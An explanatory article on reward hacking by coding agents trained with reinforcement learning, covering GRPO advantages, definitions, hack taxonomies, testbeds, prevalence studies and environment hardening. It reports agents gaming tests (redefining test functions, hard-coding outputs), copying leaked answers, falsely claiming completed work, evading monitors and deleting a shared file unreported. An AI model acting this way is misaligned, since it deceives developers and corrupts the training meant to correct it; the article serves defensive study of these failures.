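# Detecting and limiting reward hacking when coding agents are trained by reinforcement learning

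## How coding agents are trained on test results, and what counts as reward hacking

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and edit code on its own until it submits a solution. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that led to higher scores more likely. The score usually comes from running tests, so nobody has to read the code to grade it. Reward hacking happens when the model learns to get a high score without doing the task.

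Reward hacking is older than language models. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a boat in a racing game that spun in circles picking up power-ups instead of following the course. Coding agents have more opportunities for reward hacking than the boat had because they can execute code. NIST, the US standards institute, noted in November 2025 that this ability opens many new routes to unintended solutions.

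### From a task to a reward

Training starts from an environment, which is a task together with its files, tools, tests and scoring code. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) builds environments from GitHub pull requests that fixed a reported issue. Its pipeline separates the fix from the tests that came with it, returns the repository to its broken state, and packs everything into a container with one script that outputs "pass" or "fail". The script must output "fail" for the broken code and "pass" for the repaired code. If it doesn't, a separate agent reworks it.

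During training, the model receives the issue and the broken repository and tries to fix the code. One complete attempt, including every action and the final code, is called a rollout. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, a rollout contains tens or hundreds of tool calls. After the attempt ends, the environment copies in the tests, runs them on the final files, and assigns a training reward of 1.0 if all of them pass and 0.0 otherwise. This is also called the proxy reward, because it stands in for the intended result, a correct program written by permitted means. The whole rollout receives this single reward, which depends on the final files regardless of how the agent produced them.

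Controlled experiments on reward hacking tend to use a smaller version of this setup. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming puzzles, with 16 puzzles per training step and 16 rollouts per puzzle. A rollout earned 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3.0 if it passed all the tests, for a total of 3.5. The researchers deliberately left a loophole, a flaw that lets a rollout earn the training reward without achieving the intended result. The model could supply its own test function, which replaced the real one.

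### How rewards become a push on the weights

A widely used method for turning these rewards into new weights is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO has no absolute standard of a good score. It samples a group of K rollouts on the same task and compares each with the rest, and the result of that comparison is the rollout's advantage. In the centered form, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean reward:

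Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

A positive advantage makes a rollout's tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so when a rollout uses a trick to pass the tests, training reinforces the trick as much as the sensible code around it. The full objective also contains a clipping term, which limits how far one update can move the token probabilities, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but neither depends on how a rollout earned its reward.

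Researchers disagree about whether to divide by σ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) recommends against it, arguing that the division gives extra weight to tasks where nearly every rollout passes or nearly every one fails. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts only the mean.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same puzzles and rewards as Wong and colleagues, and one of its example groups shows the arithmetic for both forms. Of 16 rollouts on a puzzle, 12 compile but fail the tests, earning 0.5 each, and 4 use the loophole, earning 3.5 each. The mean reward is (4 × 3.5 + 12 × 0.5) / 16 = 1.25. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 27, and dividing by 15 for the unbiased estimate gives a variance of 1.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.34.

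| Rollout | Number | Reward | Centered advantage | Normalized advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 4 | 3.5 | +2.25 | +1.68 |
| Failure | 12 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.56 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, divide by 16 instead of 15 when computing σ. That would give a hack an advantage of 1.73, which makes no substantive difference.

Now suppose that two of the four passing rollouts had solved the puzzle honestly. They would also have earned 3.5, so the mean and σ would not have changed, and all four would still have received +1.68. The formula uses only rewards, so a hack and an honest pass with the same reward get the same reinforcement. When all four passes are hacks, the group is worse than uninformative because it reinforces only hacking.

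Training reinforces a passing rollout more strongly when fewer of the other rollouts in its group pass. For a group of K rollouts with k passes, Li and colleagues give the normalized advantage of each pass as √((K − 1)(K − k) / (K·k)). In a group of 16, a lone pass gets 3.75, while each of fifteen passes gets 0.25. Bay and Yearick show that the size of the whole group's update scales with √(k(K − k)) / K, which is largest when half the rollouts pass and zero when all pass or all fail.

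These formulas imply that even a rare hack can be the only behavior that training reinforces on a hard task. If the model never solves a task but hacks it once in a hundred rollouts, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain no hack and contribute nothing to the update. Nearly all the others will contain exactly one hack, which gets an advantage of 3.75, the largest a pass can have.

### A cheap check and a costly one

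Li and colleagues distinguish a weak verifier, an easy-to-run check that determines the training reward, from a strong verifier, which takes more resources to run but measures the intended result more closely. In the LeetCode experiments, the strong verifier is the puzzle's real test suite, run where the model's own test function cannot replace it. A rollout that passes both checks is correct, one that passes only the weak check is a hack, and one that fails the weak check is a failure.

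For realistic tasks, it often takes too many resources to base every reward on the strong verifier, which would be the obvious fix. Developers audit instead, which means running the strong verifier on selected rollouts that passed the weak one. Whether hacking stops depends a good deal on which rollouts they select and what reward they give a caught hack.

Li and colleagues assume, however, that their strong verifier is reliable and that its errors do not depend on the model. This seems fair for a puzzle with dozens of test cases on one small function. It's a much bigger assumption for a change to a real repository, where the Qwen Team found task instructions that referred to private Slack discussions and tests that required the original developer's typos. The team thinks that every verifier remains a proxy for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two.

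### What counts as a reward hack

The formal definition comes from Skalse and colleagues. Take the proxy reward and the true reward, and write J for the expected total reward that a policy, meaning a way of behaving, collects under each. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of behaviour raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the owner pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (1 against 0) but a lower true reward (1 against 2), so the rewards are hackable. If the owner pays for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable for a robot that either cleans a room or leaves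 it. But the same paper proves that once the comparison covers all policies, including ones that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant. So nearly any useful test-based reward is hackable in principle, though it remains open whether an agent will find the hack in a particular training run.

Someone reading training logs needs a rule for judging single rollouts, and this definition does not supply one. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a counterfactual rule, under which a response is a hack if it earns the proxy reward while the loophole exists but fails once the loophole is removed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead judges whole policies, and defines hacking as a fall in true reward below that of a base policy, such as typical human driving in its traffic example. That threshold works less well for coding than for traffic control, because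 a model could keep solving the same share of puzzles honestly as before, hack all the rest, and never fall below it.

For coding runs, the working definition of a reward hack is therefore a rollout that earns the training reward through a loophole, which is close to the counterfactual definition. An honest failure is easy to distinguish from a hack because it doesn't pass the tests and earns little or no reward.

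Accidental passes are harder to classify. A wrong program can pass because the tests are thin. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites one study in which larger test suites exposed wrong programs that the original suites had accepted, and another that found incorrect patches passing the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repository bugs. The Qwen Team treats both accidents and hacks as false positives. In an accident, the test design passively lets the error through, while in a hack, the agent actively exploits something. The distinction helps with repairs, because thin tests need more cases, while a leaked answer must be put out of the agent's reach. But the training update reinforces both equally strongly, and a rule based only on the two verifiers will count accidents as hacks too.

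At the other end is deliberate tampering, where the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward. Skalse and colleagues regard it as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could in principle forbid tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar line between a flawed reward and an environment with too few constraints, and also describes it as fuzzy. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 categories of exploits in code. Replacing a test function falls somewhere between the two ends.

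The word "deliberate" also needs care, because it implies a motive. The Alignment Forum post *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that the reward hacking observed so far is almost always an unintended solution to a task, with little sign of models pursuing the reward signal itself. In an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude toward editing its own reward function, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Because different motives can produce identical behaviour, as the post also points out, a label on a rollout is safer when it records what the code did rather than why the model wrote it.

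### Where the labels disagree

Researchers classify the same rollouts differently, even when the loophole and the set of puzzles are the same. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) also trained Qwen models on LeetCode puzzles with a replaceable test function. They call a replacement harmful if it accepts a trivial placeholder, rejects the reference solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests.

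| What the rollout does | Wong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the tests and passes its own, but fails the real ones | Reward hacking | Hack | Hack |
| Replaces the tests and passes both its own and the real ones | Correct; attempted reward hacking | Hack, if the replacement is harmful | Correct |
| Replaces the tests and fails both its own and the real ones | Attempted reward hacking | Hack, if the replacement is harmful | Failure |

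Deng and colleagues chose their definition to catch the intent to hack even when the program works, while Li and colleagues care about whether the reward went to a correct program. The hack rate, the share of rollouts at a training step that are hacks, can therefore differ between two papers just because they count hacks differently. So can onset, the step at which the hack rate first crosses a threshold, which Deng and colleagues set at one half.

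Reward hacking is harder to define when the prompt permits the shortcut. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses prompts that range from forbidding hacks to requesting them, and one tells the model that its only goal is to make the grading script pass. A model that games the script under that prompt has followed its instructions. Another set of environments from Deng and colleagues uses a milder prompt, which asks for the most minimalist code and says that it should pass the examples shown, but adds that correctness counts. They count hard-coding the examples as a hack only if the program fails every other test, and they label a partly correct program "other".

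The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* explains that people talk past each other because they use the term both for exploiting a misspecified training reward and for "task gaming", which means cheating on a task as the prompt states it. A shortcut that the prompt permits can exploit the reward without being task gaming. NIST writes about evaluations, where a model gets no training reward for cheating, and defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood.

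The developer's intent seems the right test for hacking in a training run too, because even if the prompt allowed the hack, the reward went to something other than the intended result. Permission may still change what the model learns. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a line in the training prompt named the loophole, and two Qwen models used it nearly 100% of the time. When the line was removed at test time, hacking almost vanished. This is a good reason to log permitted hacks separately, but not to leave them out of the hack rate.

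What counts as reward hacking also depends on which information an agent may use. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), a study of repository tasks, counts it as cheating when an agent seeks out material that dates from after the task's starting point or contains the answer. Browsing the project history with a routine command counts as honest work, even if a later fix shows up, and so does reproducing a fix that the model remembers from its training data. The exemption for memory is more debatable, because a developer may want to reward reasoning about unfamiliar code, and reproducing a remembered patch involves little of it.

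### The order of work

Whoever is responsible for the run first checks the environments for loopholes before the first update, because a loophole closed then doesn't have to be detected later. Some loopholes will survive this check, so once training is under way, audits are used to measure how far the training reward has moved away from the intended result.

Individual hacks are detected by a monitor, a classifier or language model that flags suspicious rollouts based on their code, actions, written reasoning or the model's internal states. Developers then use the flags to correct the training update, either through a penalty, which lowers the reward of a flagged rollout, or through screening, which drops the rollout altogether. However, Wong and colleagues found that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it. Where the reward is a measurement, such as how fast a program runs,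 developers can cap it so that implausibly good results bring no extra reward. If hacking takes over anyway, the remaining option is a rollback, in which the developer discards the recent training and resumes from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights.

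## What reward hacking looks like in coding runs and how it spreads

Hacks in coding runs differ mainly in what the agent attacks, which can be the tests, the answer the tests check for, the source of the solution, or the report of the work. Sorting hacks by target helps developers identify which part of the environment to repair.

### What the agent attacks

An agent attacks the tests when it changes what they check or keeps them from running. It may delete a failing test, weaken its condition, or replace a checking function with one that always passes. Changing the problem also counts. In *Countdown-Code*, whose tasks are arithmetic puzzles, one model left the checking code alone and changed the target number to one it could reach. An agent can also disrupt the scoring from outside, such as by crashing the grader. This earns reward only if the environment treats a crash as a pass. *Reward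 Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives such attempts no credit but logs them. Where the reward is a measured speed, as in training on GPU code, the agent can tamper with the timing.

In an attack on the answer, the agent leaves the tests intact and writes code that returns the right outputs for the cases it can see or guess, without implementing a general method. The crude version is a table of expected outputs. In subtler versions, the program handles only the boundary values or code paths that the tests cover. These are hard to tell from accidental passes, because an honest but careless programmer also forgets edge cases that nobody tests.

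When the agent attacks the source of the solution, it submits a correct solution that it found rather than worked out. One of Thaman's tasks asks the agent to search a 50 MB log for records that meet certain conditions, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the task folder, found an index that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers in two calls. The output was correct, so even a perfect test suite would have passed it. Checking the final files can't catch this kind of hack, however strong the verifier, so the developer has to examine the agent's actions during the run.

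The last target is the agent's report, in which it claims work it did not do. Another of Thaman's tasks asks for a trained classifier and a file with its scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never loaded the classifier, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a milder case. An agent updating a set of tests removed one it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests.

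Whether a false claim is a reward hack depends on how the reward is computed. If the reward comes only from tests, the agent's closing message doesn't affect it. A false claim can affect the reward when the agent's report is itself a scored file, or when a language model reads the agent's summary to grade the work.

Most of the 54 categories in TRACE, a benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, fit these four targets. Test modification, runtime manipulation and timing exploits are mostly attacks on the tests. Test-case targeting and coverage gaming are attacks on the answer, while information leakage and tool abuse concern the source. But TRACE has no category for a false claim of success. The nearest is unused code that makes a program look more complete.

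Nearly a third of TRACE's categories fit none of the four targets. They describe poor code, such as needlessly slow algorithms, excessive comments and padded documentation. Under a pass-or-fail reward, poor code that legitimately passes the tests is not a hack. It becomes one if the developer also rewards style or readability, so a run with that kind of reward needs a fifth target, the quality score.

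A few of TRACE's categories are too broad to use as labels in a training run. One covers taking hints from the task description, which any honest agent does. Another covers recognizing a familiar problem and adapting a remembered solution, which Gui counts as honest work.

About 39% of the examples in TRACE contain more than one type of hack, most commonly modifying the tests while targeting specific test cases. A log of hacks should therefore allow several labels per rollout. Developers can't use TRACE to predict which types will occur most often, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 was prompted to write the examples from the list of categories.

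### Two open testbeds

Researchers have released two small environments where anyone can watch a model learn reward hacking. Each has a known loophole and an exact check of the intended result, so every rollout gets a reliable label.

In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment, the model can exploit a loophole by redefining the function that tests its code. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can redefine it. Wong and colleagues think a researcher could easily create this loophole by accident, by loading the test code before running the model's code in the same process. The environment has 992 training puzzles and 113 evaluation puzzles, all of medium or hard difficulty. The researchers left out training puzzles that Qwen3-4B already solved in all 16 attempts. Before training, the model scored about 20% on the training puzzles and about 12% on the evaluation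 puzzles.

At that point, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of rollouts, or about one every four or five training steps at 256 rollouts per step. That was enough for it to find the loophole, and it was hacking within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked on about 79% of evaluation attempts, averaged over three runs. In another 14%, it solved the puzzle correctly but replaced the test function anyway, so about 93% of its answers replaced the function.

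The same model hacked about 0% of the time when trained on the same puzzles without the loophole, which strongly suggests that the loophole caused the hacking. But it's unclear whether the model was cheating or had misread the prompt as a request to write tests. Wong and colleagues tried two clearer prompts. One explained how the function should behave, and the other made clear that defining it would override the evaluation. The model learned to hack under both, although the rate was only about 21% with the more detailed explanation. Each variant ran only once, so some or all of the drop could be noise. Confusion may have caused some of the early hacking in the main setup, but it can't explain why the model still hacked when the prompt stated the consequences.

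A run takes about three hours on four H200 GPUs, so it is practical to repeat with many different interventions. The setup's simplicity makes it less realistic, since the model writes one short program with no tools or files and has only one loophole to find.

*Countdown-Code* is closer to repository work because the model can write to two files. The task is to reach a target by combining a set of numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each number exactly once. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other holds the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the answer passes the test and 0 otherwise. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle with the original numbers.

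When the researchers trained eight instruction-tuned models directly in this environment, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle. Evidently, a reachable loophole is not enough to cause hacking, at least over a run of this length.

### Hacks inherited from fine-tuning

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked examples, often written by a stronger model. For *Countdown-Code*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 such examples, occasionally cheating when it could not find a solution. The researchers then applied a common filter, keeping only the 15,599 examples that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks. The filter could not have removed them, because a hack passes the tests by definition. Discarding honest failures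 also slightly raises the share of hacks.

Those few examples changed the outcome for several models that had resisted hacking before. All of them still hacked at a rate near zero when reinforcement learning began. The hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then peaked at 80% to 90% during training and passed 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

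Comparing models with and without fine-tuning does not separate the effect of the hacks from that of the other 15,400 examples. A second experiment does this better by using fine-tuning sets of exactly 2,000 examples, with clean examples swapped for hacks until hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20%. In all three small models tested, hacking took off latest with the 5% set. Llama3.2-3B ended with a hacking rate near 80% with all three sets. With the 5% set, the rate levelled off at about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and about 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, while the sets with more hacks brought both models to roughly 45% to 52%.

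The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama3.2-3B saw nearly 200 hacks in the large set and stayed below 20%, but 100 hacks in a set of 2,000 took it to 80%. Earlier work on data poisoning found instead that a fixed number of bad examples was enough, whatever the dataset's size. Clean examples may also protect against hacking, since Qwen2.5-3B's 19% is well below the 60% that the instruction-tuned version of the model reached with no fine-tuning on examples.

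Fine-tuning also passed on a particular way of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on o4-mini's examples, targeted the test file in nearly all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking by itself, never touched that file and changed the target number every time. Because this compares only two models, the contrast could be partly due to other differences between them. Still, a developer who finds one type of hack spreading in a run has good reason to search the fine-tuning data for it.

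### Why a rare hack grows

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a language model, borrows from population genetics to describe how behaviours spread under GRPO. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of rollouts, and those rollouts have a mean advantage of Ā. Each batch then changes the behaviour's log-weight, the logarithm of its relative weight in what the model does, by

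Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour grows quickly if it is common, if it earns much more than the alternatives, or both.

The advantages in a group average out to zero. So if the behaviour's reward lies g standard deviations above the alternatives, its mean advantage is g(1 − π), and the formula becomes

Δθ = κη · g · π(1 − π)

With g held constant, the push on a behaviour found in 1% of rollouts is about one twenty-fifth of the push on one found in half of them. The behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once nearly every rollout shows it and few without it remain for comparison. This fits the LeetCode runs, where hacking became regular only after dozens of steps. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates a similar pattern under the name "rich-get-richer dynamics".

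In practice, g varies, which is why hard tasks are dangerous. Under Li and colleagues' formula, a hack that is the only pass in a group of 16 receives eight times as much reinforcement as it would alongside twelve honest passes. Qwen3-4B failed about four out of five attempts at its training puzzles, so many groups had few honest passes.

Fine-tuning on hacks raises the other factor, π, before reinforcement learning begins. The Beam report found that behaviours in the fine-tuned model help predict what reinforcement learning will produce, but that their frequency can change dramatically during training. Its predictions for 318 training runs combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward. Those runs targeted alignment-related behaviours, so applying the formula to loopholes is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

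Hacks and honest solutions that pass earn the same reward and get the same advantage within a group. Hacking probably displaces honest solutions because it works on nearly every task, while honest code works on only some. Once the model replaces the test function in most rollouts, the rest of its code no longer affects the reward, and training stops selecting for correctness. Both testbeds show signs of this. In *Countdown-Code*, some models abandoned correct solutions as hacking rose. Late in some LeetCode runs, the model kept replacing the test function, but its answers shifted from correct to wrong.

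A production run has thousands of environments with different flaws, and the model might learn separate tricks or something more general. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) studies this question using Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

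Redefining one particular test function earns reward only where that flaw exists, while a habit of finding out how the score is computed can earn reward wherever there is any flaw. *Physics of RL* shows in a toy mathematical model that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided that the training is diverse enough. The diversity required, plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic axes, is almost a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor.

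This remains mostly a prediction about large runs. The hacking researchers have observed so far shows little sign that models pursue the reward itself. But *Countdown-Code* reports some evidence that more than a single trick can spread. Models that had learned to hack the arithmetic game also hacked on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, by copying values from the visible tests or returning fixed outputs. Closing one loophole halfway through a run may therefore not return the model to its earlier behavior.

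### How common hacking is in released models

Four recent studies, including those of Thaman and Zhang, measured how often released models cheat or mislead on coding and other agent tasks. The other two are Gui's investigation of repository tasks and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds details of Gray Swan's design.

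| Study | Tasks | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 models; 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks per model, with shortcuts available | Any logged exploit, even if the output is correct | 0% to 13.9% |
| Gui | Unseen repository problems in an environment where the answer cannot leak | Attempts to recover the answer | Nearly every model tried |
| Zhang | About 8,600 real sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and from Transluce, a research organization | Severe cases of weakening oversight or overselling success | 1.9% and 1.8% in SWE-chat; 0.0% and 0.1% at Transluce |
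| Gray Swan | 20 models; 25 scenarios built on ordinary tasks | Tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task, or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% |

Thaman's tasks all have an honest solution, and the prompt doesn't mention evaluation or monitoring. Thaman uses fixed rules to search the logs for exploits, such as reading the grader's files. He checked 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 94% of the flags. He found no missed hacks in 50 unflagged runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest hack rate, at 0%, though the sample is too small to rule out an occasional hack.

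The most informative pair is DeepSeek-V3 at 0.6% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 13.9%. The two share an architecture and pretraining, but developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The comparison supports the view that reinforcement learning caused the gap, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because all of the later training differed between the two models.

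Gui's environment contains no answer to find, so the study measures what models try when they are stuck. The models searched the project history for the later fix, then the version-control system's internal storage, and then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Thaman similarly found that models that almost never hacked on standard tasks hacked more on harder versions. Gui argues that the models learned the shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer. This fits the way GRPO reinforces hacks on hard tasks, but a finished model's behaviour cannot show where the model learned that behaviour.

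Zhang's figures come closest to measuring everyday use. A language model judged each session against a detailed rubric, which Zhang refined mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases. Misbehaviour counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as pushing unreviewed code to production. These agents were not receiving a training reward, and many of the incidents would not count as reward hacks in a training run. Rates were near zero in Transluce's own traffic, which suggests that they depend heavily on users, tasks and tools. Zhang also warns against ranking models by these data, because each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

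Gray Swan's tests include the newest models and cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to Faisal. The company's definition of cheating includes much more than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

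These percentages are not directly comparable, so we can't conclude from them, for example, that real sessions are safer than Thaman's tasks. Zhang divides by all sessions, including those that gave the agent little reason or opportunity to cheat, while Thaman and Gray Swan divide by runs of tasks built to reveal cheating. Zhang's headline rates exclude everything below the severe level, whereas Thaman can count a single look at the grader's files as an exploit. Hacking also depends strongly on task difficulty, so the mix of easy and hard tasks affects any average. Even if the tasks were identical, we could infer little about the late-2026 models in Gray Swan's tracker from Thaman's results, which cover models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5.

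Detection adds another source of error. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in cybersecurity tasks. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST presents its figures as what its current tool detected and makes no absolute claim about any model. A better detector could raise a model's measured rate even if the model hadn't changed.

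Comparisons within one study are safer, provided that every model was given the same tasks and checked with the same detector. Even a reliably measured low rate may not stay low during a training run. Qwen3-4B began at 0.09%, lower than any nonzero rate that Thaman or Gray Swan reported for the models above, and reached 79% after 200 training steps with one loophole open.

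## Checking environments before training starts

Wong and colleagues left their loophole open on purpose, but developers of production models want to close as many as they can before training starts. A run may draw on thousands of environments, more than anyone can read, so developers leave much of the checking to scripts and other language models.

*MiMo-V2.6* (LLM-Core Xiaomi, 2026) describes one such set of checks in detail. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, published the paper in October 2026 to document two new language models. Reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million, and 68% of the tasks were coding tasks.

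### Confirming that the task can be solved

If no honest solution can pass the tests, GRPO can reinforce only hacks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments that are vulnerable to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

Many tasks are missing basic components. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared training data from SWE-smith, a public collection of 59,136 tasks in which an agent must repair bugs inserted into real Python projects. They found that 18,033 tasks, about 30%, had no problem statement, and 1,265 lacked the starting version of the code. They removed these tasks. They also removed tasks with more than 200 tests, because large test suites used too much computing power.

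For tasks that come with a reference fix, Xiaomi, like the Qwen Team, runs the tests before and after applying the fix. Xiaomi also requires tests for existing behaviour to pass both times. The results must stay the same across eight reruns, because a flaky test makes the reward partly random. Even so, a test that gives the wrong result one time in ten has a 43% chance of going undetected.

This shows only that one solution passes. The tests may still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones. To find out, Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times, then gives an auditing agent all four attempts, the tests, the reference fix and the full logs. The auditor first writes down what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. A passing attempt that looks wrong suggests that the tests check too little, while a failing attempt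 that looks correct suggests that the tests are too strict or that there was a technical fault.

Overly strict tests are common, at least among hard tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified in which the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions.

A task can also be solvable in principle but too hard for the model in training. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents partly on CodeWorld, a set of feature-building tasks. Their screening model made eight attempts at each of 3,122 new CodeWorld tasks and never solved 2,566 of them. Until the model improves, only a hack can pass these tasks, as with impossible ones. To balance difficulty, He and colleagues limited such tasks to about 1,000 of their 6,000 training examples. This limit should also reduce the number of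 groups of attempts in which a hack is the only pass.

### Removing leaked solutions

Repository tasks leak easily because the real fix already exists. Gui explains that the environment starts from an old version of the project, but careless preparation can leave the later history in place. Zhang and colleagues found that 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts in one early run had used a leaked copy of the solution. Among rollouts that earned a reward, the share was 42.84%, so training was often reinforcing the use of leaked solutions.

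Leaked solutions can raise a model's score in a way that looks like progress. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a weekend at the AI company Poolside when a model in training jumped 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repository tasks. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agent had been finding reference solutions in the project history.

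| Where the solution was | Who saw agents use it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project history after the starting version | Zhang and colleagues; He and colleagues; Adams and colleagues | Delete the later history or hide all of it |
| Build outputs and duplicate source folders | Zhang and colleagues | Delete them |
| Installed copies and package caches | Zhang and colleagues | Delete copies of the target project |
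| Upstream code, newer releases and issue discussions online | Xiaomi; He and colleagues; Adams and colleagues | Block the network or allow only listed services |

This cleanup has to come after the solvability check, because applying the reference fix can create a leak. Xiaomi found that building a project with the fix in place can leave traces of the solution, so it deletes build logs, test outputs, leftover patches and compiled files, and cleans caches outside the repository. It keeps third-party packages so that the agent can still rebuild the project offline.

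Developers disagree about how much history to remove. Xiaomi keeps everything up to the starting version, while He and colleagues disable the version-control commands and hide the history entirely. Hiding it is safer but takes away information that programmers normally use. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which documents another lab's coding models, describes a compromise for terminal tasks. The lab deletes the history unless a task needs it, in which case it checks the agent's commands before running them.

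Network access is harder to control. When Poolside tried to block GitHub, it found that the setup and scoring steps needed the site to install software, and that agents had legitimate reasons to read other packages' source code. Adams and colleagues report that even with GitHub blocked, agents looked for solutions in web archives, package registries and other code hosts, though not always successfully.

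Poolside also added a line to the prompt that forbade copying solutions from the web or the project history. In early tests on a checkpoint especially prone to hacking, this reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. The line also makes it fairer for a developer to penalize an agent for copying, since the prompt ruled it out.

### Protecting the tests

Next, the developer has to keep the agent from changing how its work is scored. Zhang and colleagues isolate the test files and restore protected copies, so the agent's edits to the tests cannot affect the score.

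Restoring files doesn't prevent every hack that can happen while the tests run. The hack in the LeetCode environment, for example, involved no edits to test files. A developer also has to check what the submitted program can reach during scoring, including any expected outputs held in memory.

### Letting an agent search for exploits

The checks so far cover loopholes that developers already know about. Running the model on each task and reading the results works poorly for finding others, because early hacks are too rare. At Qwen3-4B's initial hacking rate of 0.09%, 100 ordinary attempts have a 91% chance of containing no hacks.

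Xiaomi instead uses a hack agent, a model instructed to earn the reward illegitimately. The company gives it examples of hacks from early experiments, and the agent tries these while looking for new ones. It found many that had never appeared in training and that the cleanup had missed. Xiaomi then improved the cleanup and access restrictions and ran the agent again. Repeated runs exposed further weaknesses, and Xiaomi's rule was to stop when the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

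Two other papers from 2026 also automate the repairs. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, one model attacks an environment and another repairs it, until the attacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out. The researchers first examined 1,968 terminal tasks from five benchmarks and found that current models could hack 323 of them (16%) without seeing the scoring code.

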